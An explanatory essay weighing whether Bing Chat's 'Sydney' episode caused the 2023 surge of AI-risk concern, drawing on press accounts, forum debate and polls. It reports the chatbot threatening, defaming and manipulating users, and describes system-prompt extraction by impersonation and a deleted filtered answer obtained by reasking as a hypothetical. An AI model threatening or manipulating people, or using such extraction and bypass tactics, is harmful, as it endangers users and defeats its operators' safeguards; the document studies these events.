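# Did Bing's "Sydney" chatbot set off the 2023 wave of concern about AI risk?

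## What Bing's chatbot said, and what happened by the end of May 2023

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for Bing Chat, the chatbot the company added to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. People now mostly use the name for the moody and at times threatening character that Bing Chat displayed in its first ten days, before Microsoft limited the length of its conversations. In that time the chatbot threatened several users, accused a reporter of murder and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife.

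Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) multiplied in the months that followed. In March, signatories of an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In May, researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people have since credited Sydney with setting off these warnings. That is hard to test because ChatGPT was also spreading, OpenAI announced a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and campaigners who had worried about AI for years were already at work. Much of the argument depends on the order of these events.

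### Two chatbots in ten weeks

OpenAI, a San Francisco company in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT lets users converse with a large language model, a program that learns from a vast quantity of text to predict which words come next. It gained more than 100 million users in about two months, growing faster than any earlier application. By February, many people had used a fluent chatbot that sometimes made things up, but they had seldom encountered a rude one. Matt O'Brien noted in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, an Associated Press (AP) report, that ChatGPT usually dodged provocative questions or declined to engage.

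Like ChatGPT, Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's technology, but it could also search the web during a conversation, whereas ChatGPT at that time had no information from after 2021. Microsoft opened the service to people on a waiting list, and within days they were posting screenshots.

### The threats

Microsoft steered the chatbot with hidden instructions in plain English, given to the model before each conversation. On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print them. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, did the same a day later by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI, and posted the result on Twitter. According to the instructions, the chatbot's code name was Sydney, it must not disclose that name, and its replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Microsoft later confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

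On 14 February von Hagen asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting the rules from him mattered more than not harming him. It searched for his name, found his tweets about the instructions, called him a potential threat and said, "My rules are more important than not harming you." This looks more spontaneous in a screenshot than it was, because the chatbot was choosing between two options in the question, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced in full in *Bing*. The same reply promised not to harm von Hagen "unless you harm me first", threatened to report him to the authorities and closed with a smiling emoji.

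Some of the exchanges were merely absurd. One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the film was not out yet because it was still 2022. When the user objected, it told him that he had "not been a good user" and offered him a button to admit that he was wrong. Alarm was not the only reaction, or even the obvious one. Willison, who collected these examples on 15 February, had been laughing out loud at them all day.

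The chatbot treated O'Brien worse. In a long conversation, it complained about AP's earlier coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s, and made remarks about his height, face and teeth. At one point it erased a toxic answer within seconds and replaced it with a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot.

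Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording of the chatbot on 16 February. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reports that the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", among other threats, and then deleted its messages. Lazar wrote in his caption, which My Modern Met reprinted, that the chatbot threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to the columnist Kevin Roose.

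Von Hagen, O'Brien and apparently Lazar had all talked with the chatbot about its own publicity. Because it could search the web, it could look up what people had written about it and argue with critics by name. A threat that names a real person makes a much more striking screenshot than a generic insult. The chatbot could not carry out its threats, since it could only run searches and write text in a chat box.

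### Kevin Roose's two hours

The conversation that made Sydney famous took place on the evening of 14 February and lasted more than two hours. The New York Times published Roose's account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), with the full transcript on 16 February, and put the story on its front page.

Roose began with mild questions. He asked the chatbot for its name, then its code name, and then whether the code name was Sydney, which the press had already reported. When he asked how it felt about its rules and whether it wanted to change any, it said that it felt good about them and did not want to change any. He also asked what stressed it out. Its answers up to this point were cheerful, if a little needy. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that a person hides and represses, and asked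 what the chatbot's was like. It replied that it was just a chat mode and did not know whether it had one. Roose asked it to try to "tap into that feeling" and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot produced the widely quoted lines about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive only after this request, and it prefaced them with a reminder that "this is not the real me".

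Roose then asked which destructive acts might satisfy the chatbot's shadow self. A safety filter deleted the answer, so he asked again as a pure hypothetical. This time the answer stayed visible, and it listed hacking into websites, spreading propaganda and manipulating users into doing dangerous things. When he asked for something darker, the chatbot wrote about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and the filter deleted that answer too. The chatbot then asked to change the subject, called him pushy and manipulative, and told him to go away. He apologised, and the conversation became friendly again.

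The chatbot declared its love for Roose after about an hour. He describes this as coming "out of nowhere", but the transcript only partly supports that. Shortly beforehand, the chatbot had asked whether he believed, trusted and liked it, and he had answered "i trust you and i like you!" Among other things, it offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for one it had never told anyone. It replied that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with him. The program works by continuing text in a plausible way, and the conversation before that reply already contained most of a confession scene.

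Roose did not invite the chatbot's persistence. For much of the next hour, he brought up films and programming languages and said he was happily married, but the chatbot returned to love every time. It told him that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to talking about love.

Roose wrote that Sydney was not sentient and that he had deliberately pushed it out of its comfort zone. He suspected that it had drawn on science fiction or followed the lead of his questions. Still, he had trouble sleeping, and he took back the praise he had given the new Bing a week earlier. He decided that the chatbot was "not ready for human contact", and he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems. He now worried that they would learn to persuade people to commit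 destructive acts, and perhaps eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts of their own. That last worry is about as close as the column comes to the fears of extinction that filled the news in May.

### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on conversation

On 15 February, the day before the column appeared, Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering. The post also said that the model tended to reflect the tone of the questions it received, an explanation that Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* found more interesting. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar point to Roose about teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path", but admitted that he did not know why it had confessed its love.

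The length of the conversation explains Roose's case reasonably well, but not the others. O'Brien saw the chatbot turn defensive after a handful of questions, and von Hagen had probably sent only one message, because the reply that threatened him opened with the chatbot's standard greeting. A better explanation for those two cases is that the chatbot echoed the user's tone or the hostile situation the user had described.

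On 17 February Microsoft acted on its own diagnosis. Its second post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, announced a cap of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and reassured users that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft later loosened the caps in stages, to the relief of users who had complained that the service was now useless. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in an interview carried in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) that the strange exchanges were "literally a handful of examples" among testers who by then numbered a million. He may well have been right about the proportion. The original Sydney was available for ten days to people who had signed up, and nearly everybody else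 knew it from screenshots and newspapers.

### Why it behaved unlike ChatGPT

Some of the differences are documented. Bing Chat could search the web, had instructions to be entertaining, and ran on a newer model. Accounts of how Microsoft had trained that model are guesswork.

OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. After reading the leaked instructions, Willison guessed that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written rules instead. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that it was "utterly bizarre" of Microsoft to have removed ChatGPT's guardrails, though Microsoft could have removed them only if the model it received had them.

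In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without more training, which supports Willison's guess. Business Today (2023) summarised the report and added that Microsoft had needed months of work to make long conversations safe again. However, a New Yorker article from late 2023, which relied heavily on Microsoft's account, listed human feedback as part of the preparation. Too little training with human feedback remains the most likely explanation, but it is still an inference.

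Microsoft took five weeks to identify the model behind the new Bing. In February it would say only that Bing used a next-generation model, and O'Brien's report linked it to GPT-3.5, the technology behind ChatGPT. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire remarked that people had largely assumed this. The chatbot that frightened Roose in February was therefore running on an early version of GPT-4, though most readers of his column had no way of knowing that. This makes it hard to weigh Sydney and GPT-4 against each other as separate causes of alarm.

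### The complaint from India

A user had already reported a conversation like Roose's when Scott told him that such conversations "would be impossible to discover in the lab". On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. By Gupta's account, it had turned hostile after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, highlighted a passage in which it also declared itself "perfect and superior".

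Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reports that the support agent who answered was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Nothing more came of the post until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, pointed it out on the social network Mastodon. The day before, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

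Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, though they closely resemble what American users saw three months later. It is also uncertain which model wrote them. Microsoft said at the time that its Indian tests, which began in late 2020, had used "earlier models". But according to Windows Central, The Wall Street Journal later found that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. An investigation in The New Yorker in April 2026 dated the test to 2022, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Gupta may therefore have met much the same system as Roose did, but the exchange appeared on a support forum rather than a front page and alarmed no one.

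### From February to May 2023

The events that later arguments about Sydney appeal to fell within fifteen weeks.

- **16 February:** The New York Times publishes Roose's column and the transcript.
- **14 March:** OpenAI announces GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing Chat has been running on it.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, dates its open letter asking for a pause; the letter makes the news about a week later.
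- **1 May:** News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies at a US Senate hearing on AI.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.

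## Four views of what Sydney changed

The catalyst claim, that Sydney set off the alarm about AI in 2023, has three versions. The strong version is that the wave of warnings that spring would not have happened without Sydney. The middle version is that the wave was coming anyway, and Sydney brought it forward or made it bigger. The weak version is that Sydney only gave people a vivid example of a danger they would have come to fear regardless.

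Hardly anyone would dispute the weak version. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell made the point in a remark to Bloomberg that also appears in Tom's Guide's *AI expert sounds alarm on Bing ChatGPT*. She said that a year earlier, people would probably not have believed that a chatbot could persuasively urge someone to hurt another person or leave a husband, but "now people see how that can happen". The strong version is much harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened that spring if Microsoft had launched a polite chatbot, which nobody can observe.

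People also mean different things by "Sydney". Usually they mean the chatbot's behaviour, such as its threats and declarations of love. Some mean Microsoft's launch, in which one of the world's largest companies rushed out an unready product to get ahead of Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* criticises Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for celebrating the idea of a race even as his company let its chatbot threaten users. *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, published in Gary Marcus's newsletter, faults Microsoft for releasing the chatbot when it probably knew of disturbing incidents. Others mean the underlying model's abilities, which raise a different fear from that of a rude chatbot. Roose wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot* that "this A.I.'s emergent abilities" frightened him.

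How much Sydney mattered as a catalyst depends on whether people were reacting to the chatbot's behaviour or to the underlying model's ability. If the behaviour caused the concern, a politer Bing Chat would have frightened almost nobody. If the ability caused it, GPT-4 would have frightened people a month later anyway, and Sydney only brought the concern forward by about four weeks.

### Sydney as the turning point

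People who fear AI and people who think that fear is a panic both say that Sydney set off the 2023 wave of concern. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher in the second group, makes the case most clearly in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*. The press was sceptical when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced in June 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. When ChatGPT came out, journalists wrote about copyright and students cheating on essays. Weiss-Blatt calls Roose's story "a turning point", after which news outlets tried to outdo each other, until TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023. She quotes Microsoft's Kevin Scott, who said that a company would normally fix a bug and apologise to the customer, but this bug happened to become one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history.

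Scott's remark is good evidence that the story reached a great many people, but it doesn't show what they concluded from it. Apart from that remark, Weiss-Blatt's account relies on the order of events. GPT-4, two open letters and Hinton's departure from Google all came between Roose's column and the TIME cover, and any of them might have had as much effect.

On LessWrong, a forum where many members had worried about AI for years, one user declared within days that *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. The term "fire alarm" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, who used it for an event that lets people act on a danger without embarrassment. The poster claimed to have no status to lose and volunteered to be one of the "weirdos who panic when everyone else is calm", hoping that more respectable people would follow.

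The post's author worried mainly because Bing Chat had handled a tricky question far better than ChatGPT, and so probably ran on GPT-4. The second worry was the chatbot's character, which nobody at Microsoft seemed to have designed, and whose naive, emotional manner would make good cover for a manipulator. The author also worried about Microsoft's remedy, because a company that could control its model properly would not need to cut conversations off after a set number of messages. The post hardly mentions the threats to users.

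The comments under the post contain most of the arguments in the later debate. One commenter, a self-described layman, had expected Microsoft to withdraw the chatbot within a day of the threat to von Hagen. They predicted that the public would now pay attention because Sydney had "scared the hell out of the media", whereas journalists had never really used ChatGPT. The claim about ChatGPT is doubtful, given how much journalists had written about it over the winter, but media alarm is a plausible route from a handful of conversations to mass concern.

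Another commenter found Sydney scary, but "in expected ways", and did not understand why the reaction to it was so strong. The commenter argued that Bing Chat was about as capable as one would expect GPT-4 to be, that older models could already play nasty characters, and that anybody who had watched users break ChatGPT's rules already knew how careless the companies were. The commenter also doubted that Sydney could teach the public why AI might be an existential risk, because a malicious character suggests the wrong problem and probably the wrong fix.

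One newcomer to the forum gives some support to that doubt. The newcomer, who had a little training in machine learning, thought the poster was treating a text predictor as a person and was not persuaded. They found the replies about AI's abilities more convincing, including the argument that a sufficiently good text predictor could speed up research into more dangerous kinds of AI. For this one reader, Sydney's character made the argument less convincing.

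Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, reported in *AI #1*, his roundup of that February, that people "who had not previously freaked out" were now doing so. He wrote that it would not bother him much if the chatbot sometimes developed an attitude, since a user could restart the chat. He called the rush to release it the core story. He accepted the explanation of Gwern Branwen, a widely read independent writer on AI, who suspected, as Willison did, that Microsoft had skipped the human feedback because it was hurrying to release a GPT-4 model before Google's chatbot came out.

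Mowshowitz also passed on a caution from the researcher John Wentworth, who doubted that most of the famous exchanges were examples of misalignment, in which a system works against its makers' intentions. A model can print a threat to kill someone without planning anything. So some of the people most prepared to find Sydney alarming thought its behaviour proved little. Sydney did have at least one traceable effect on Mowshowitz. He had written about AI before, but he started the roundup, which became a weekly series, because he had so many browser tabs open about Bing.

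Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, turned to activism most wholeheartedly. In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he wrote that Sydney was too incoherent to be a global threat, but that Microsoft's willingness to release it showed what the companies would do with something stronger. He complained that the AI safety movement had been asking companies "very politely" to keep humanity alive, and argued that it should copy climate activists and use panic, lobbying and outrage. He recommended throwing soup and signed a petition to unplug Bing.

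Hoel also remarked that panic about AI still seemed confined to a small online niche. His remark is useful evidence about timing because he wanted the panic to spread and would have been glad to report that it had. ChatGPT had been out for more than two months and, as far as he could see, had not produced mass fear of extinction. But he was writing while the Sydney story was still breaking, so he could not have known whether Sydney would produce it.

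Publicity for Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) gives little support to the idea that Sydney set off the wave of concern. The publisher's description calls his account of the conversation "worldwide news", which is a claim about fame, not influence. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (October 2026) introduces the book by remarking that the world "is awakening" to the threats from AI, and attributes this to recent reports of AI agents defying their makers. This wording suggests that Sydney had not already alerted the world to those threats.

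Wikipedia's claim that the Sydney incident led to a renewed wave of calls for regulation began as one person's summary. In June 2025 JD-P (2025), a LessWrong user, posted a copy of the article containing that claim on the code-sharing site GitHub and described the article as "basically solely written by me". The *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* on Branwen's website lists the Wikipedia draft under the surname Pressman. The sentence cites a Fortune article from 21 February 2023, which predates GPT-4 and both open letters. The claim may well be true of that week, but it should not count as independent support for the view that Sydney caused what happened in March and May.

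### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the cause

The main rival explanation is that people became worried because they could try the systems themselves. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had spent about twelve years trying to reduce existential risk, gave this explanation in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He credited OpenAI with releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible, so that society could discuss AI in concrete terms.

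However, Critch was furious with Microsoft. He wanted governments to ban it from training large models and to force a recall of its "most badly-behaved products", which he declined to name in case they found his post through a web search and took offence. After observing "Microsoft's recent behavior", he raised his estimate of the chance that a single out-of-control AI would cause human extinction from 10–15% to 15–25%.

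So Critch thought that the public had learned from OpenAI's products, while he had learned something from Microsoft's, mostly about the company. This gives the catalyst claim limited support. The launch of Bing Chat made him more worried, but he had already been worried since 2010.

A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* went further than Critch and called ChatGPT "by far, the best thing to happen to AI x-risk discussion" since Yudkowsky's early essays. Someone then asked whether Microsoft should get even more of the credit, because Bing Chat had behaved worse than ChatGPT and Microsoft had released it more carelessly.

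The commenter thought Sydney had not set off the concern, because Bing Chat was so obviously botched. When a company barely tries to make its product safe, its failure suggests only that it should have tried, not that the problem is difficult, as repeated failures despite hard work would. The commenter admitted not having checked this with any ordinary people. Carelessness could easily have the opposite effect, since a careless company is frightening if people expect it to build the next system too, which seems to be how Critch saw it. The commenter also argued that most popular articles were about ChatGPT, and that regular use changes people's intuitions more than a few headlines do. This argument is more persuasive, given how few people had ever used Sydney.

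Another reply pointed out that any of the candidates could have frightened the public without making a difference, if something else would have done so at about the same time. The commenter, who was passing on someone else's argument, guessed that Google and others were only about six months from their own releases, but suspected that the pace had mattered. If Bing Chat and GPT-4 had not followed ChatGPT so quickly, people might have got used to each system before the next one arrived, and never felt that things were moving fast. On this account, no single release was the cause, and Sydney contributed by being the second of three releases in quick succession. This is a form of the middle version, and it would hold even if Sydney had not threatened anybody.

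Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, so Sydney and GPT-4 are not separate causes of concern about the model's ability. The fire-alarm poster, Branwen and Mowshowitz all suspected in February that they were looking at GPT-4, and their reactions to its intelligence were reactions to both.

The effect of Sydney's behaviour is easier to separate from the effect of the model's ability. The public saw the model behave erratically for ten days in February, then saw a much better-behaved version from OpenAI from the middle of March. People who became alarmed before 14 March because of the threats were reacting to Sydney's behaviour, while those who were unmoved by Roose's column but became alarmed after trying GPT-4 were reacting to ability. It is harder to tell with people who followed both stories and first spoke up at the end of March, and they include many of the people of most interest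 here.

### Organised and funded advocacy

Weiss-Blatt does not think Roose's story did all this by itself, and much of her article is about money. By her count, organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its resources, had put half a billion dollars into existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She writes that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. She argues that a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" produced the outbreak of concern that the public took to be spontaneous.

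A reader replied that the people she calls doomers had been saying the same things for more than a decade, and that what had changed was AI. Earlier software, such as Microsoft's animated paperclip Clippy, had not called for Senate hearings. A commenter on the fire-alarm post had made a similar point about Sydney, saying that the alarm had been "going off for years" and that many people finally heard it with Bing.

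The reply is a good one, because funding that had been flowing since 2014 cannot by itself explain why the public started listening in 2023. But the funding may explain why the response came so quickly and took the form it did. The Future of Life Institute dated its letter five weeks after Roose's column and eight days after the announcement of GPT-4, which would have been difficult for people starting from nothing. With no other guidance, someone reading about a chatbot telling a columnist to leave his wife might have concluded that Microsoft should test its products better. It took people with a prepared argument to connect that story with human extinction.

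The funding argument, as Weiss-Blatt makes it, has two weaknesses. Her half a billion dollars is a total for the whole field, and she does not say how much of it paid for campaigning and how much for research. She also notes that many who signed the pause letter did not believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. If so, they signed for reasons other than a funded belief in extinction risk.

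None of this conflicts with her remark about the turning point, because the organisations could have been ready for years and still have needed an audience. That leaves open whether Sydney brought them that audience or ChatGPT already had.

### Sydney as a joke

Branwen took Sydney very seriously, but he makes the best case that it could not have changed many minds. People who doubt that AI is dangerous often promise to reconsider after a warning shot, a failure that does little harm but reveals a serious danger. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, written about a year and a half after the episode, Branwen objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

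Branwen argues that a warning shot, by definition, has to be a case in which nothing very bad happened, because people would otherwise call it a disaster. The system responsible will usually be too weak to do harm, and its attempt will look incompetent or even sweet. Branwen compares it to a small child who coldly threatens to kill a parent, which is funny because everyone expects the child to grow out of it. The company then patches the problem, as Microsoft did, and the novelty wears off. People who already feared AI see a near miss, while everyone else sees a minor bug. So people who promise to reconsider after a warning shot are only promising to change their minds if something convinces them.

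Sydney fits this description well. People set its outbursts to music and made memes of them, and in August 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY". In online discussions in 2023, some commenters had predicted that the public would find the chatbot's tantrums childish and rather cute, or would remember misaligned AI as a problem with Bing that Microsoft had already shut down. Others in the same discussions thought the headlines showed that the public might be ready to see AI as harmful.

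But Branwen goes too far when he says that Sydney demonstrates why there will be no warning shots. His own argument implies that the same event can be a warning shot for one person and a joke for another. Sydney plainly was a warning shot for Hoel, and to some extent for Critch. How many others saw it that way, and whether they had any influence, are empirical questions that a definition of "warning shot" can't settle.

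A more recent view goes against the idea of a public turning point in 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views when earlier warnings had not. Part of his answer in Fortune is that AI was still "mostly a story of astonishment" when Hinton left Google in May 2023. Hinton had no meaningful public backlash to build on, so his warning had to succeed on its merits. By 2026, a majority of Americans opposed new data centres, and the same message reached people who were already angry.

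Lichtenberg does not mention Sydney and cites no polls from 2023 to support his description of the public mood. People can also worry about a technology long before they organise against it. Still, if he is even roughly right, Sydney left nothing that Hinton could use three months later, which would weaken the case that it was a turning point.

Lichtenberg does describe one mechanism that would fit the claim that Sydney was a catalyst. In an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. The claim may be true or false, and related research suggests that something quite arbitrary can start the process. The snowballing headlines Weiss-Blatt describes would be an example, with Roose's column starting the cascade. Lichtenberg himself applies the idea to 2026.

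### Two questions that divide the views

These views imply different timing for any rise in public worry in the polls. If Sydney's behaviour was the turning point, worry should have risen noticeably in the 26 days between Roose's column and the announcement of GPT-4. If ChatGPT was responsible, the rise should have started over the winter, when people were first using it. If most people laughed at Sydney, polls should show little change until the open letters, or perhaps until much later.

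The other question is whether the people who wrote, signed and reported the warnings did so because of Sydney. They could have acted without any change in public opinion, and a few dozen of them mattered more to that spring's events than millions of survey respondents. Some of them mentioned Sydney, but that doesn't show it influenced them, because a campaigner who had been worried for a decade would naturally cite the most famous recent example whether or not it had affected the decision to speak.

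## Whether public opinion moved after Sydney

Americans became much more concerned about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, but the available polls cannot show how much of the rise came from Sydney. To measure that, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before Roose's column appeared and again between then and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 in mid-March. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of 45 surveys last updated in January 2024, includes no such pair, no monthly series with readings in January, late February and late March, and no poll about Bing's chatbot. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026), comparable long-run data on AI is rare, and YouGov's two recurring surveys come out only twice a year.

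### Worry before Bing Chat

Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a majority of Americans already said they were worried that AI could threaten human existence. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) telephoned 805 adults from 26 to 30 January, and 55% said they were very worried (25%) or somewhat worried (30%) that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Monmouth released the results on 15 February, so they are easy to mistake for a reaction to Sydney.

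The Monmouth University Poll had asked 1,005 adults the same question in the spring of 2015, when 44% were worried. The 11-point rise is larger than sampling error would explain, but it could have happened at any time in those eight years. ChatGPT is the obvious possible cause, since 60% of the 2023 sample had heard of it or similar products. However, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which is odd if the news caused the worry. Opinion on more ordinary harms had not changed. In both years, about four in ten expected AI to do more harm than good, and nearly three-quarters thought it would hurt jobs.

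Sydney cannot have created a worry that most people already reported, so the claim that it set off the public's concern is hard to defend. It could still have deepened that concern. AI Impacts lists no later Monmouth poll with the same question, so the best poll from just before Sydney cannot be compared with a matching one from just after.

### The rise between December 2022 and August 2023

Three survey questions were asked both before and after February 2023. Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. YouGov asked 1,000 people in January 2023 and 1,500 in May whether AI-based text generation was good or bad for society; AI Impacts lists both results. The Existential Risk Observatory (2023), which campaigns for caution about AI, asked people online to name three events that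 could cause human extinction in the next century, and counted how many named AI without prompting.

| Answer | Before Sydney | After Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |
| AI text generation is bad for society | 36% (January 2023) | 34% (May 2023) |
| AI text generation is good for society | 13% (January 2023) | 19% (May 2023) |
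| Names AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction | 6.9% (December 2022) | 12.3% (April 2023) |

Pew's poll is by far the best of these. It surveyed 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023, and its question had produced nearly the same answer in 2021 (37%) as in December 2022. The 2021 wording differed slightly, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows no other important change. One or more things therefore made Americans more wary in the first seven months of 2023. The increase lasted, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share as 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

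These figures count against Lichtenberg's description of AI in May 2023 as "mostly a story of astonishment". In December 2022, more than twice as many people were already mainly concerned as mainly excited, and by August 2023 it was five times as many.

But Pew's rise cannot be credited to Sydney. Pew's December interviews took place only two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so most of ChatGPT's spread falls between the two polls, as do GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's warnings, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. GPT-4 was announced 26 days after Roose's column, and those days make up about a ninth of the interval. At a steady pace, concern would have risen less than two points in that time. Two polls of 1,000 people each cannot reliably detect a change of less than about four points, so even perfectly timed polls would have picked up Sydney's effect only if it had caused a sudden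 jump.

Pew's question also covers much more than the fear that AI will escape control. Someone newly worried about privacy or their job would have given the same answer as someone alarmed by Roose's transcript.

Growing awareness of AI doesn't explain the rise either. The share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33%, but they were less concerned than people who had heard only "a little" in both December and August, so their growing share should have slightly lowered overall concern. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among people who had heard a little. It's plausible that the news itself had become more alarming, but Hinton and the two open letters would explain that just as well as Sydney.

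YouGov's question about text generation is more relevant to Sydney, which was a text generator. The share of people who thought chatbots were bad for society fell by two points, which is within the margin of error, and the share who thought they were good for society rose by six. If the episode had left a lasting bad impression of chatbots, the first share should have risen. A short scare in February might have faded by May, and people may have been thinking of student essays when they answered. Even so, this is the best polling evidence that Sydney's behaviour did no lasting damage to the reputation of chatbots, though it is little help in judging whether people became more afraid of future systems.

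The unprompted answers did change in the direction we would expect if Sydney had been a catalyst. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, and at least 80% of its participants in April knew of ChatGPT. But it did not test this explanation against others, and the pause letter had also been in the news by April. The sample was 350 volunteers from an online panel, and only about 43 of them (12.3%) named AI when asked what might cause human extinction.

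### The weeks after the column

The polls taken in March and early April have no earlier results to compare with, but they give some idea of how many people the story could have reached. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) interviewed 1,327 adults from 20 to 23 March, five weeks after Roose's column, and 62% had heard little or nothing about ChatGPT. Bing Chat had far fewer users and is unlikely to have been better known. A Public First poll of 2,052 people, which AI Impacts dates to 19 March, asked about seven dangers over the next 50 years. AI came sixth, although 56% said it worried them. The median respondent put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within a century at 1%.

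None of this is consistent with a national panic about Sydney. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) also casts some doubt on the idea that people learned to fear AI by using ChatGPT. Of the 2,203 adults surveyed from 3 to 6 April, 67% said they had not used any AI application in the past month. Most Americans who were worried that spring must have become worried through something other than regular use, such as news, films or other people.

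### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

In the most quoted poll of that spring, YouGov asked 20,810 adults on 3 April how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all.

This suggests the public was alarmed, but no known poll asked the question before Sydney, and the first to ask it came within a week of the pause letter making the news. In December 2014, the month Stephen Hawking warned about AI, a YouGov poll found that 27% thought AI "probably would" end humanity. The difference between 27% and 46% should not be read as a rise, because people can be concerned about something they think probably won't happen.

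Critics also objected that the question before the one about extinction had quoted the pause letter's warning about "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people just before they answered. The extinction question also did not let people say that AI could not end humanity. In response, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It moved the question about the pause to later in the survey, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which one in ten did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so the order of the questions had apparently not mattered much.

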